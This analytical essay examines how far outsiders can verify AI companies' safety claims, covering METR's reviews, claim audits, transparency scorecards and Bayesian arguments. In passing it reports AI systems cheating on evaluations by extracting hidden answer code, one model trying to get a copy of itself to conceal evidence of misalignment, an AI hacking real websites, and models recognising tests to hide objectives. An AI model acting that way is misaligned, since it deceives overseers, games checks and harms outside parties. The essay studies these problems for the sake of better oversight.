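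Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had measured the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and other Claude models on its own tasks. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately shown METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough by itself. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

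This is consistent, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The months of uneventful public use came after Opus 4.6 was released, so they could not have supported the decision to release it. The review therefore gives good reason to believe that the model was low-risk, but rather less reason to trust how Anthropic reached the same view in February.

For each major claim, METR rated the reasoning, the presentation of the evidence and its own agreement separately. However, it called a flaw "critical" only if the flaw made it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It found no critical flaws because outside evidence had already persuaded it of that conclusion. METR says that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some flaws critical if the answers had fallen short. A reader might take "no critical issues" as praise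 for Anthropic's evidence, when it partly reflects the evidence METR had from elsewhere.

### Two versions of the same review

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27, 2026. The original covers the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops two complaints. One was about the miscounted response, which METR had rated a significant issue. The other was that the Risk Report left out the word "modest" when describing the survey, in which staff had judged the model with only modest improvements to its supporting software. METR's overall verdict is the same in both versions.

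The updated review is therefore more favorable about how Anthropic presented its evidence, based on edits that Anthropic had not yet made. METR says so in a footnote, and its web page recommends the original. METR was right to publish both, because readers of the updated version alone would see no complaint about the count and might never learn that there had been an error.

The February text of the Risk Report has the uncorrected sentence. As of May 26, 2026, Anthropic's public log of developments in its safety policy had no entry responding to the review or announcing a revised Risk Report. The company does record small corrections elsewhere. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for the same model lists a benchmark score corrected from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. A change from sixteen answers to fifteen could be recorded the same way, in one line.

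METR's agreement also covers only one section of the Risk Report. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The company later disclosed the gap itself, and its February assurance may well have been sincere. But a company can sincerely make a false assertion when it doesn't know its own systems well enough, so asking for good faith doesn't prevent such errors.

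Two days after receiving the reviews, Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The log does not link the change to METR. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the next Risk Report, in August.

### Who could have blocked the report on GPT-5.6 Sol?

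Readers also need to know whether the evaluator was free to publish what it found. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a "note on independence" disclosing that METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

In a footnote, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not pass judgment on conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, has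 a nearly identical note.

A company's right to block reports matters even if it didn't block the one being read. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 80 reassuring and 20 alarming, and companies block half of the alarming ones. The public would see 90 reports, 80 of them reassuring, and all 90 could be honest. METR's statement that it changed nothing is good evidence about this post, but not about reports that never appeared.

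OpenAI did at least allow METR to publish some unflattering material. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also published private information that OpenAI had shared about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

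The cheating also made the main measurement, the time horizon, unreliable. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, similar scores had only backed up METR's own measurement, but here much of the conclusion depended on them. The post lists updated questionnaire answers among the materials OpenAI provided, but it has no table matching assertions to assumptions. Such a table would have been more useful here than in 2025, because METR relied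 more on information from OpenAI.

METR also drew some reassurance from the model's bad behaviour, reasoning that since OpenAI's monitoring had caught fairly obvious misconduct, it would probably catch worse. A future model with a cleaner record might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

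Events at Anthropic suggest that this reassurance should be modest. Zvi recounts that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. A company's reported incidents show that its monitoring catches some things, but not what share.

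### How reviewers mark private evidence

The terms of these reviews vary. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its Risk Report entirely, a broader power than OpenAI had. But it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already has an arrangement close to that. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to a METR thread in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

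At the start of that four-company report, METR also says that, except where noted, it left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This helps readers, who can't otherwise know whether the missing material is trivial or the main reason for a finding. They still have to take METR's word for it, but a false statement would put METR's reputation at risk as well as the companies'.

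The evaluators who reviewed Anthropic's reports say what kind of private evidence they saw. In a pilot, METR (2025) listed existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. These probably deserve different amounts of trust, because a company writes its answers knowing that a reviewer will read them, while an internal document may predate the review. The documents in the pilot included an Anthropic team's draft critique of the company's report.

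In its review of a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside organisations that use it, METR (2026) also tries to mark each place where private evidence informed a conclusion. METR read the report's unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. In its review of the automated research section, by contrast, METR reports seeing some of the underlying evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep it private.

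Reviewers without private access have to make a much broader assumption. Zvi, who assessed Anthropic's August report as an outsider, called it a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He found several of its claims hard to evaluate from outside, but he still criticized its reasoning at length, objecting, for example, that ruling out eight listed routes to disaster doesn't rule out unlisted ones. However, he could not have discovered an omission like the missing survey answer just by reading the report carefully.

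None of these documents reports all three of the following: who supplied each fact, whether anyone checked it, and what would happen to the conclusion if it were wrong. An evaluator of the invented malware filter could do so in three sentences: "We sent the 2,000 requests ourselves and counted 1,940 blocks. The company told us that the filter we tested is the one in its product, but we did not check. If it is a different filter, our 97 percent figure does not apply to the product."

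## How many published claims can outsiders check?

METR has reviewed a few reports closely, but those reviews can't show how common checkable claims are. Other researchers have counted claims, promises or disclosures across many companies. Their main figures range from 21 percent to about 53 percent, partly because they counted different things.

### Two audits of individual claims

Two audits on the website of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, come closest to measuring how many published claims outsiders can check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Under a six-field rubric, only 21 percent were "directly verifiable".

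The other claims failed for three main reasons, which the invented malware filter can illustrate. One was ambiguous wording, such as "reliably blocks malware requests". Another was an incomplete description of the test, as when a developer reports 97 percent but doesn't say what counted as a block. The third was that outsiders lacked access to something the evaluation depends on, such as a private set of requests. Security is a plausible excuse mainly for withholding access, because a company can usually define "blocks" without helping an attacker.

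Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. The 21 percent figure represents 13 of 61 claims. If the 61 were a random sample of all such claims, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 33 percent. The sample may not be random, and claims from the same document probably resemble one another, since a developer who leaves out the test settings once is likely to do so again. If the correlation between claims in the same document were 0.2, the 61 claims would carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 11 to 36 percent. Neither interval accounts for the choice of which sentences to count as claims.

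The 21 percent figure is the share of claims that a reader could test, which says nothing about how many would pass.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule used a three-level scale aligned with the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI.

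| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | about 42% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | about 46% | 28.1% |

Mahule resampled the data many times, a method called bootstrapping, and got an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 percent for the share of well-supported claims. The standard formula for 412 independent claims gives almost the same range, so the bootstrap probably treated the claims as independent. They come from only 92 documents, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

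The result for safety claims is even less certain. The smallest number of safety claims that fits both published percentages is 57, with 15 well supported and 16 unsubstantiated. In that case, 142 of the other 355 claims (40 percent) would be well supported, and the gap between the two groups would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The next number that fits is 114, which would make the gap much harder to attribute to chance.

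### Why the two percentages can't be compared

The 38 percent and 21 percent figures measure different things, so they don't imply a true value of around 30 percent. Mahule graded how well published material supports a claim, while Chaudhury asked whether a reader could validate it.

A claim can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the filter's developer publishes a careful report with the method, the scoring rules and results for each type of malware, but keeps the 2,000 requests secret. A grader could reasonably call the 97 percent claim well supported even though no reader can rerun the test. If the developer instead publishes ten requests and everything needed to run them, and claims only that the filter blocked all ten, any reader could verify that result, but it would be poor support for a claim about malware requests in general.

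The headline figure also depends on how strict the researcher's standard is. If Mahule had counted every claim with at least some support, the figure would have been about 80 percent instead of 38. "Directly verifiable" is likewise a strict standard, and a claim that narrowly misses it may still give a reader plenty to examine.

The samples differ too. Chaudhury set out to study disclosures by frontier labs, whereas Mahule's sample includes Hugging Face, which hosts models from developers of every size, and HELM, where an outside group runs the tests. Mahule's overall figure therefore combines developers' claims about their own models with an outside group's test reports.

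### Scoring companies on their promises

Other researchers score companies instead of claims. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws), protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

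Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator the documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent.

The paper gives an average score of 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results section, but the company scores it lists average 52.5 percent. The discrepancy is larger for the security of model weights, where the abstract gives 17 percent and the results section 22.9 percent. The paper's details support 17 percent. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators for weight security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. No company met all three, so Google and Amazon must have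 met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent. Readers can work this out because Wang and colleagues published each score with a justification and references.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its weights well and kept the details private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it. They also note that the security commitment is a poor fit for some signatories, which do little model development.

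A commitment that didn't apply to a company could lower its score in one area and raise it in another. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on watermarking, the practice of marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, but many earned their points automatically because they made no audio or image models.

A company could also earn a point without keeping its promise in full. Wang and colleagues credited a constructive step even if the company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

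In the same study, two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them (75.6 percent). Two people scoring by coin toss would have agreed on about half. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to vague commitments. The study's yes-or-no questions should be easier to grade consistently than the three-point scale and six-field rubric used in the two ICML audits, so a different grader might well have produced different percentages in those audits.

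### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader scorecard of what companies publish about their models, from training to use. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The Index and the White House study are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the White House study borrowed its method from an earlier edition of the Index.

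Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with whether anyone can check a safety claim. They include how much water a company used in training, how it organises its staff and which large customers it has. Only three cover whether the company has published the code and prompts that outsiders need to reproduce its evaluations, one each for the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, so a company could miss all three and still score 97.

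Wan and colleagues report that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contained the questions in its tests. Undisclosed overlap can undermine a result even when everything else is public. If the developer had trained the filter on the same 2,000 malware requests it later used for testing, a reader could rerun the test, get 97 percent again and learn little about how the filter handles new requests.

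The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop of about 17 points exaggerates the decline. The researchers changed many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

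### Self-reports under the Hiroshima process

The weakest evidence about whether outsiders can check claims comes from a scheme in which companies report on their own practices. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected and published organisations' answers to 39 questions about how they follow the code.

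From these answers, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as attacking their own models. That may be true, but the OECD summarised what participants wrote and didn't independently test their safeguards. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing an organisation as a participant doesn't endorse or certify it.

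*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on a particular model. This difference in scope makes it hard to compare two companies' accounts of red-teaming, for example, because one may describe a policy and the other a test. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, most of the reports contained few quantitative metrics.

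Only a third of the reports submitted under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* made extensive use of links to outside sources. This is the framework's closest measure of evidence-linked claims, but it is a rough one because a link may lead only to a policy page. Less encouragingly, about a third of the reports, overlapping with the first group, relied on references back to their own earlier answers. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of what organisations submit. The framework is now in its second version, and reports that arrived by September 1, 2026 will feed into the next review.

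### Which studies measure disclosure, and which measure support?

Publishing information is a separate task from making sure it is accurate, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues about companies' descriptions of their training data. The paper expresses doubt that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies have enough AI expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. Most of the studies above measure only whether companies publish information.

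| Study | What it measures | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Whether a reader could validate a claim | The reader has enough to test the claim, which may still be false |
| Mahule | Published support for a claim | The claim comes with good support |
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosure of conduct | The company has documented a relevant step |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure, with three indicators on reproducibility | The company has published what the indicators ask for |
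| Bogen and colleagues | The content and format of self-reports | The company has described its practices in useful detail |

Only Mahule's audit directly measures support for individual claims. Chaudhury measures whether a developer has disclosed enough for a check to begin, which is just as relevant to an outsider. Averaging these results with the scorecards would be a mistake, because a company can publish a great deal about itself without giving readers any way to test its safety claims.

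A growing number of safety documents is only weak evidence of progress. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe tests and safeguards that the companies intend to use. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework, but they need other evidence to check whether the company has followed it.

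### Are the most consequential claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who proposed the three disclosure tiers, argue that higher-stakes claims face stronger demands for openness in most of machine learning, but that in frontier AI safety they often face weaker ones. They call this an "evidential inversion".

They rank five kinds of claim by how much is at stake and how hard the claim is for outsiders to check. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test has fairly low stakes, and outsiders can reproduce it easily because the code, the trained model and the test images are public. A score on a general knowledge test is in the middle on both counts. A safety score, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, has high stakes but usually appears only as a summary statistic. Red-team findings about whether a model helps with weapons have even higher stakes, and often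 appear as prose with no test protocol. The conclusion that a model poses little risk to society comes last, and they consider it almost impossible to trace back to a method.

The ranking is plausible, but it is based on the researchers' judgement, not a count. It also compares different kinds of statement: an accuracy score is one measurement, while "this model poses little risk" is a conclusion drawn from many measurements and some guesswork. Such conclusions are hard to reproduce in any field. It would be fairer to compare a capability score with a refusal rate from a test of similar size and form.

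Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a case of unusually good disclosure, with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. This is good evidence that outsiders can't check important claims even when a developer is open by current standards. It doesn't establish an inversion, which would also require less important claims about the same model to be easier to check.

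Mahule's audit provides the best numerical support, because its safety claims were less often well supported and more often unsubstantiated than the full set. But safety claims aren't always the most consequential. A claim about a chatbot's hacking ability might count as an evaluation claim instead, yet it could matter far more than a claim that the chatbot avoids swearing, which is about safety in a loose sense.

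The mix of documents could also produce the gap. Suppose that 60 percent of 110 claims in HELM reports and 30 percent of 302 claims in model cards were well supported. These invented numbers would give Mahule's overall figure of 38 percent. If all the safety claims came from model cards and were as well supported as the other claims there, about 30 percent of them would be well supported. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the difference between 38.1 and 26.3 percent.

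The White House scores partly fit the thesis. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming in every risk area named in the commitments. The security of model weights, which matters a great deal, had the lowest average score of any commitment. But the next-lowest score that Wang and colleagues highlight, 34.4 percent, was for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Companies have good reason to advertise such rewards, so neither high stakes nor a need for secrecy explains that score well. Some companies may have had no reward scheme for their AI systems.

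The Transparency Index supports Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. They cite it as evidence that companies have become less open about methods, but changes to the indicators make that hard to judge. Wan and colleagues describe poor reproducibility as a problem with companies' evaluations generally, not just their risk evaluations. If capability tests are as hard to reproduce as risk tests, there is a gap in the evidence but no inversion.

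Judging by these counts, safety claims probably have weaker public support than other claims about AI models, but the counts don't show that claims become steadily harder to check as the stakes rise. To test that, one group of experts could rate how much harm would follow if each claim were false, while another group, without seeing those ratings, judged whether an outsider could check it. Researchers could reasonably start with Mahule's 412 claims, as long as they compared claims from the same kind of document.

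## How much more trust does public evidence deserve?

Most safety claims come without enough information for an outsider to test them. How much that matters depends on how much more a reader should trust the claims that do. The usual argument for public evidence has four steps:

1. A company gains when people believe that its product is safe.
2. A statement of safety costs little to make, so a company would often make it even if it were false.
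3. Open evidence gives other people, including rivals and critics, a chance to find an error.
4. A false claim is therefore less likely than a true one to survive scrutiny, so a reader learns more from a claim that has survived it than from a statement alone.

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't reliably verify them. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misstate their confidence, recalls Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 result that such messages carry less information as the interests of the sender and the receiver diverge, and eventually carry none. If every company said "our filter works" whether or not it was true, nobody could learn anything from the claim.

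AI companies probably aren't at that extreme. They share their customers' interest in avoiding a disaster, their employees might contradict them, and some false statements carry legal penalties. So a company's word is evidence, though weak.

*Verification Required* (2026) contrasts cheap talk with disclosure games, in which a sender can back a statement with hard evidence but chooses what to reveal. If evidence is easy to provide and verify, silence becomes suspicious. Suppose three companies have filters that block 99, 90 and 60 percent of malware requests, and buyers can't tell which is which. If no company published results, buyers would expect each filter to block the average, 83 percent, so the company with the best filter gains by publishing. The average for the other two is then 75 percent, so the company at 90 percent publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the silent company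 has the worst filter.

This hasn't happened with AI safety claims, as the audits of published claims show. One reason is that some evidence is dangerous or expensive to publish, so even a company with an excellent safeguard may stay silent. Another, according to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), is that AI firms can win users with signs of trustworthiness instead of information that users could verify. Silence about a bioweapons test is therefore only slightly suspicious.

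### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference scrutiny could make. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out 70 percent confident that a safeguard works. After learning E, which could be a statement or a test result, their confidence should be:

P(works | E) = 0.7 × P(E | works) ÷ [0.7 × P(E | works) + 0.3 × P(E | doesn't work)]

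If the company has a 0.95 probability of announcing that the safeguard works when it does, and a 0.60 probability when it doesn't, the announcement raises the reader's confidence to 0.665 ÷ 0.845, or about 79 percent. The table compares this with two kinds of public evidence.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the safeguard works | Probability if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
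| The company says that it works | 0.95 | 0.60 | 79% |
| Open evidence survives checking | 0.90 | 0.15 | 93% |
| It passes a public but poor test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 74% |

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the evidence should change the reader's belief that the safeguard works. Evidence that survives checking is six times as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't, while the company's statement is only about 1.6 times as likely. For the poor test the ratio is 1.2, so the reader learns less from it than from the company's statement, even though anyone can inspect the test.

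A statement backed by a poor public test can deserve less trust than the statement alone, because a reader who hears only the statement has to allow that the company may have run a good test in private. If the company then reveals that the poor test was its only basis for the statement, the reader's confidence should fall from 79 to about 74 percent. If the company had other, independent grounds, the test adds to them and confidence should rise to about 82 percent.

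This gives companies an incentive to hide weak tests. Readers can reduce that incentive by assuming that unpublished evidence may be just as weak.

The result also depends on how confident the reader was to begin with. A reader who gave the safeguard only a 10 percent chance of working would be 40 percent confident after seeing the good evidence survive. The calculation shows which quantities to argue about, but it can't show that public evidence is worth exactly 14 points more than a company's word, because nobody has measured how often AI companies would make a false statement or how often outsiders would miss an error.

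### From a test result to a claim

The poor test lacks validity because passing it only weakly supports the conclusion that the safeguard works. Suppose the chatbot behind the malware filter already refuses nearly all of the 2,000 test requests by itself. A filter that did nothing would then get an excellent score. Even with complete transcripts, correct arithmetic and clear scoring rules, a reader would learn almost nothing about the filter.

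*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers a three-step method for checking whether a test result supports a claim. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The brief calls the first a criterion and the second a construct. The reader then states the claim, such as "Model A can be used as a calculator" or "Model A is intelligent", and finally asks whether the evidence supports that particular claim. High scores on a standardised maths test might support the claim about the calculator but not the one about intelligence.

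Salaudeen and colleagues pose five questions for the last step, one for each kind of validity. The brief applies them to claims about what models can do but notes that they also work for claims about risk. The examples below apply them to the malware filter.

| Kind of validity | Question | How the filter test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every request is in English |
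| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established, validated standard? | The same filter does badly on a test that experts already trust |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Graders count an apology as a block even when working malware follows it |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Testers sent one message each, but attackers can send a hundred |
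| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the result? | Customers drop their own protections because of the 97 percent figure |

Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. They consider three claims that a high score might be used to support. The narrowest is that the model can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and they find that GPQA mostly supports it. A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. Supporting that would take more evidence, such as results on questions about medicine and engineering and on questions without a list of answers to pick from. The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning abilities, and they find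 GPQA largely inadequate to support it. That would require, among other things, showing that models with higher scores also tend to do better on reasoning tasks outside science.

The same score on the same 448 questions supports one of these claims but not another, so a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring "subjective", and other experts might score the claims differently. But even a generous expert would find it hard to conclude that a multiple-choice science test establishes general reasoning.

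Readers of public evidence can lower their confidence if they find such a flaw in the transcripts, an advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. But a claim can still be true when the test behind it is poor. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research even though it found the published evidence inadequate.

### Properties that behaviour may not reveal

A better test can't always fix a gap in validity. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims no test of a model's behaviour is enough. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals. Suppose one model has no such goal, while another has one and conceals it whenever it is evaluated. Both would produce the same record, so publishing every transcript wouldn't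 help readers tell them apart.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence can't support a claim that strong. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has some capability or to put bounds on how biased it is, because those properties appear in its outputs, but insufficient to show that deception or hidden objectives are absent.

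Tests are well suited to checking the claim that the malware filter blocks 97 percent of these requests, because that claim is about outputs. But outputs may not reveal whether the chatbot behind the filter has any wish to help attackers.

The argument depends on models being able to tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models did so. The experiments examined whether AI systems would act as insider threats, for instance by blackmailing people. Suppose, in the earlier 93 percent case, that an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and, when it does, passes as often as a safe one. Its chance of passing rises from 0.15 to 0.525, and the reader's confidence after a pass should be 80 percent. If the unsafe model recognises the test every time, the reader's confidence after a pass stays at the initial 70 percent.

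The paper's "cannot verify" is right if verification means ruling out a hidden objective, but behavioural tests can provide some evidence against one, because an unsafe model has to behave well in every test or risk being exposed. How much evidence a clean record provides depends on how good models are at recognising tests, which readers usually can't tell from the transcripts.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They would combine probes with experiments that disable internal components to see whether the behaviour changes and comparisons of the model before and after its safety training.

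Researchers could calculate the probes' impressive percentages only because they knew which responses were deceptive. A probe might miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought to test. Outside evaluators also rarely get access to a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, since a probe can give the same reading every time without detecting what matters. They reply that agreement between several different methods is harder to achieve by accident. They say that if a trial of the methods fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

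They also name results that would change their minds. One is evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release using behaviour alone.

### Tests that nobody sees and evidence that nobody reads

The 93 percent figure holds only if the company ran no other tests. Suppose the company ran five independent tests and published one that went well. If the safeguard doesn't work, each test still has a 15 percent chance of surviving scrutiny, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent. If the safeguard works, the company is almost certain to have a success to publish. A reader who knew about the five tests should be about 81 percent confident that the safeguard works, only slightly more than after hearing the bare statement. With ten tests, the figure falls to 74 percent.

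Even if everything a company publishes is accurate, readers can't see what it left out, just as they can't see evaluators' reports that it has blocked. They therefore need to know how many tests the company ran as well as how one of them turned out.

Someone also has to check the evidence. If nobody opens the 2,000 transcripts, a false claim survives as easily as a true one. With a 50 percent chance that a competent person checks the evidence, and assuming that unread evidence always survives, the probability of survival is 0.95 if the safeguard works and 0.575 if it doesn't. A reader who knows only that nobody has reported a problem should then be about 79 percent confident that the safeguard works, which is no better than taking the company's word. At a 20 percent chance of checking, that confidence falls to 73 percent.

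Publishing evidence is a mildly good sign even if nobody has read it, because a company with a broken safeguard can't be sure that nobody will look and may decide not to publish. The sign should be weaker if the company expects its transcripts to go unread. A record of who has checked the evidence and what they looked for could therefore be more useful to a reader than another thousand transcripts.

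People may also read the evidence and do nothing about it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes an "impact gap" between the information that developers disclose and meaningful changes in what they do. Someone might find a flaw in the filter test, post about it and get no response. The claim would then remain on the company's website, and a casual visitor could wrongly assume that it had held up under scrutiny.

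### Can verification undermine accountability?

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) examines cryptographic and statistical methods that let a company prove a specific claim about its AI while keeping the system or its data secret. To build such a method, researchers have to make assumptions that turn a messy question about governance into one a computer can answer. The paper argues that the methods share unexamined assumptions and systematic fallacies, which create loopholes for dishonest developers. People may then trust a company because its claim passed a check, even though the check missed what they cared about.

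*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a loophole of this kind in schemes based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company can use such a proof to show that its model reached a certain accuracy on an auditor's dataset. Luck and colleagues showed that by engineering the training data, a dishonest company could certify a model as more than 99 percent accurate on the audit data when it was less than 30 percent accurate on fresh examples of the same kind.

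The proof in this case is correct, since the model did get that score. But people want to know how the model will behave after the audit, and many of the schemes certify only its behavior during the audit. A false claim about later behavior would pass almost as easily as a true one, so the certificate is very weak evidence for such a claim, even if the mathematics is sound.

The objection concerns technical verification under restricted access, so it doesn't apply to all public evidence. A reader who can run the model on new examples could discover the 30 percent figure. Open evidence can have a related weakness, though, because publishing the test requests makes train-test overlap more likely in the next filter.

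The best reply to Paris and colleagues is that researchers can find and close such loopholes. After describing the attack, Luck and colleagues wrote stricter definitions of what a certificate must guarantee, designed a general protocol and proved that it meets those definitions. The flaw could be found because the original claim was exact. It is much harder to show what is wrong with a statement like "our safety team is confident", which allows all the forms of dishonesty that a bad protocol does, as well as several others.

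This reply is a good argument against abandoning verification, but Paris and colleagues don't propose that. They want the field to become more interdisciplinary and to develop non-technical checks alongside technical ones. Their warning still applies to a repaired protocol, because a proof about fresh examples of the same kind doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "treaty-grade verification" to mean assurance that holds even if the audited company takes every opportunity to cut corners and deceive. Few readers of a certificate would know whether it meets that standard, and many might assume it does.

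### When a company's word deserves more trust

In the worked example, the statement was weak evidence because the company would make it 60 percent of the time even if it were false. If a company would do so only 10 percent of the time, its statement alone should raise the reader's confidence from 70 to about 96 percent, which is higher than the open evidence raised it. The same goes for an outside evaluator who has examined private files, has no stake in the result and rarely makes mistakes. An attested claim can therefore deserve more trust than an evidence-linked one, but the reader needs some reason to believe that whoever makes the claim would rarely make it if it were false.

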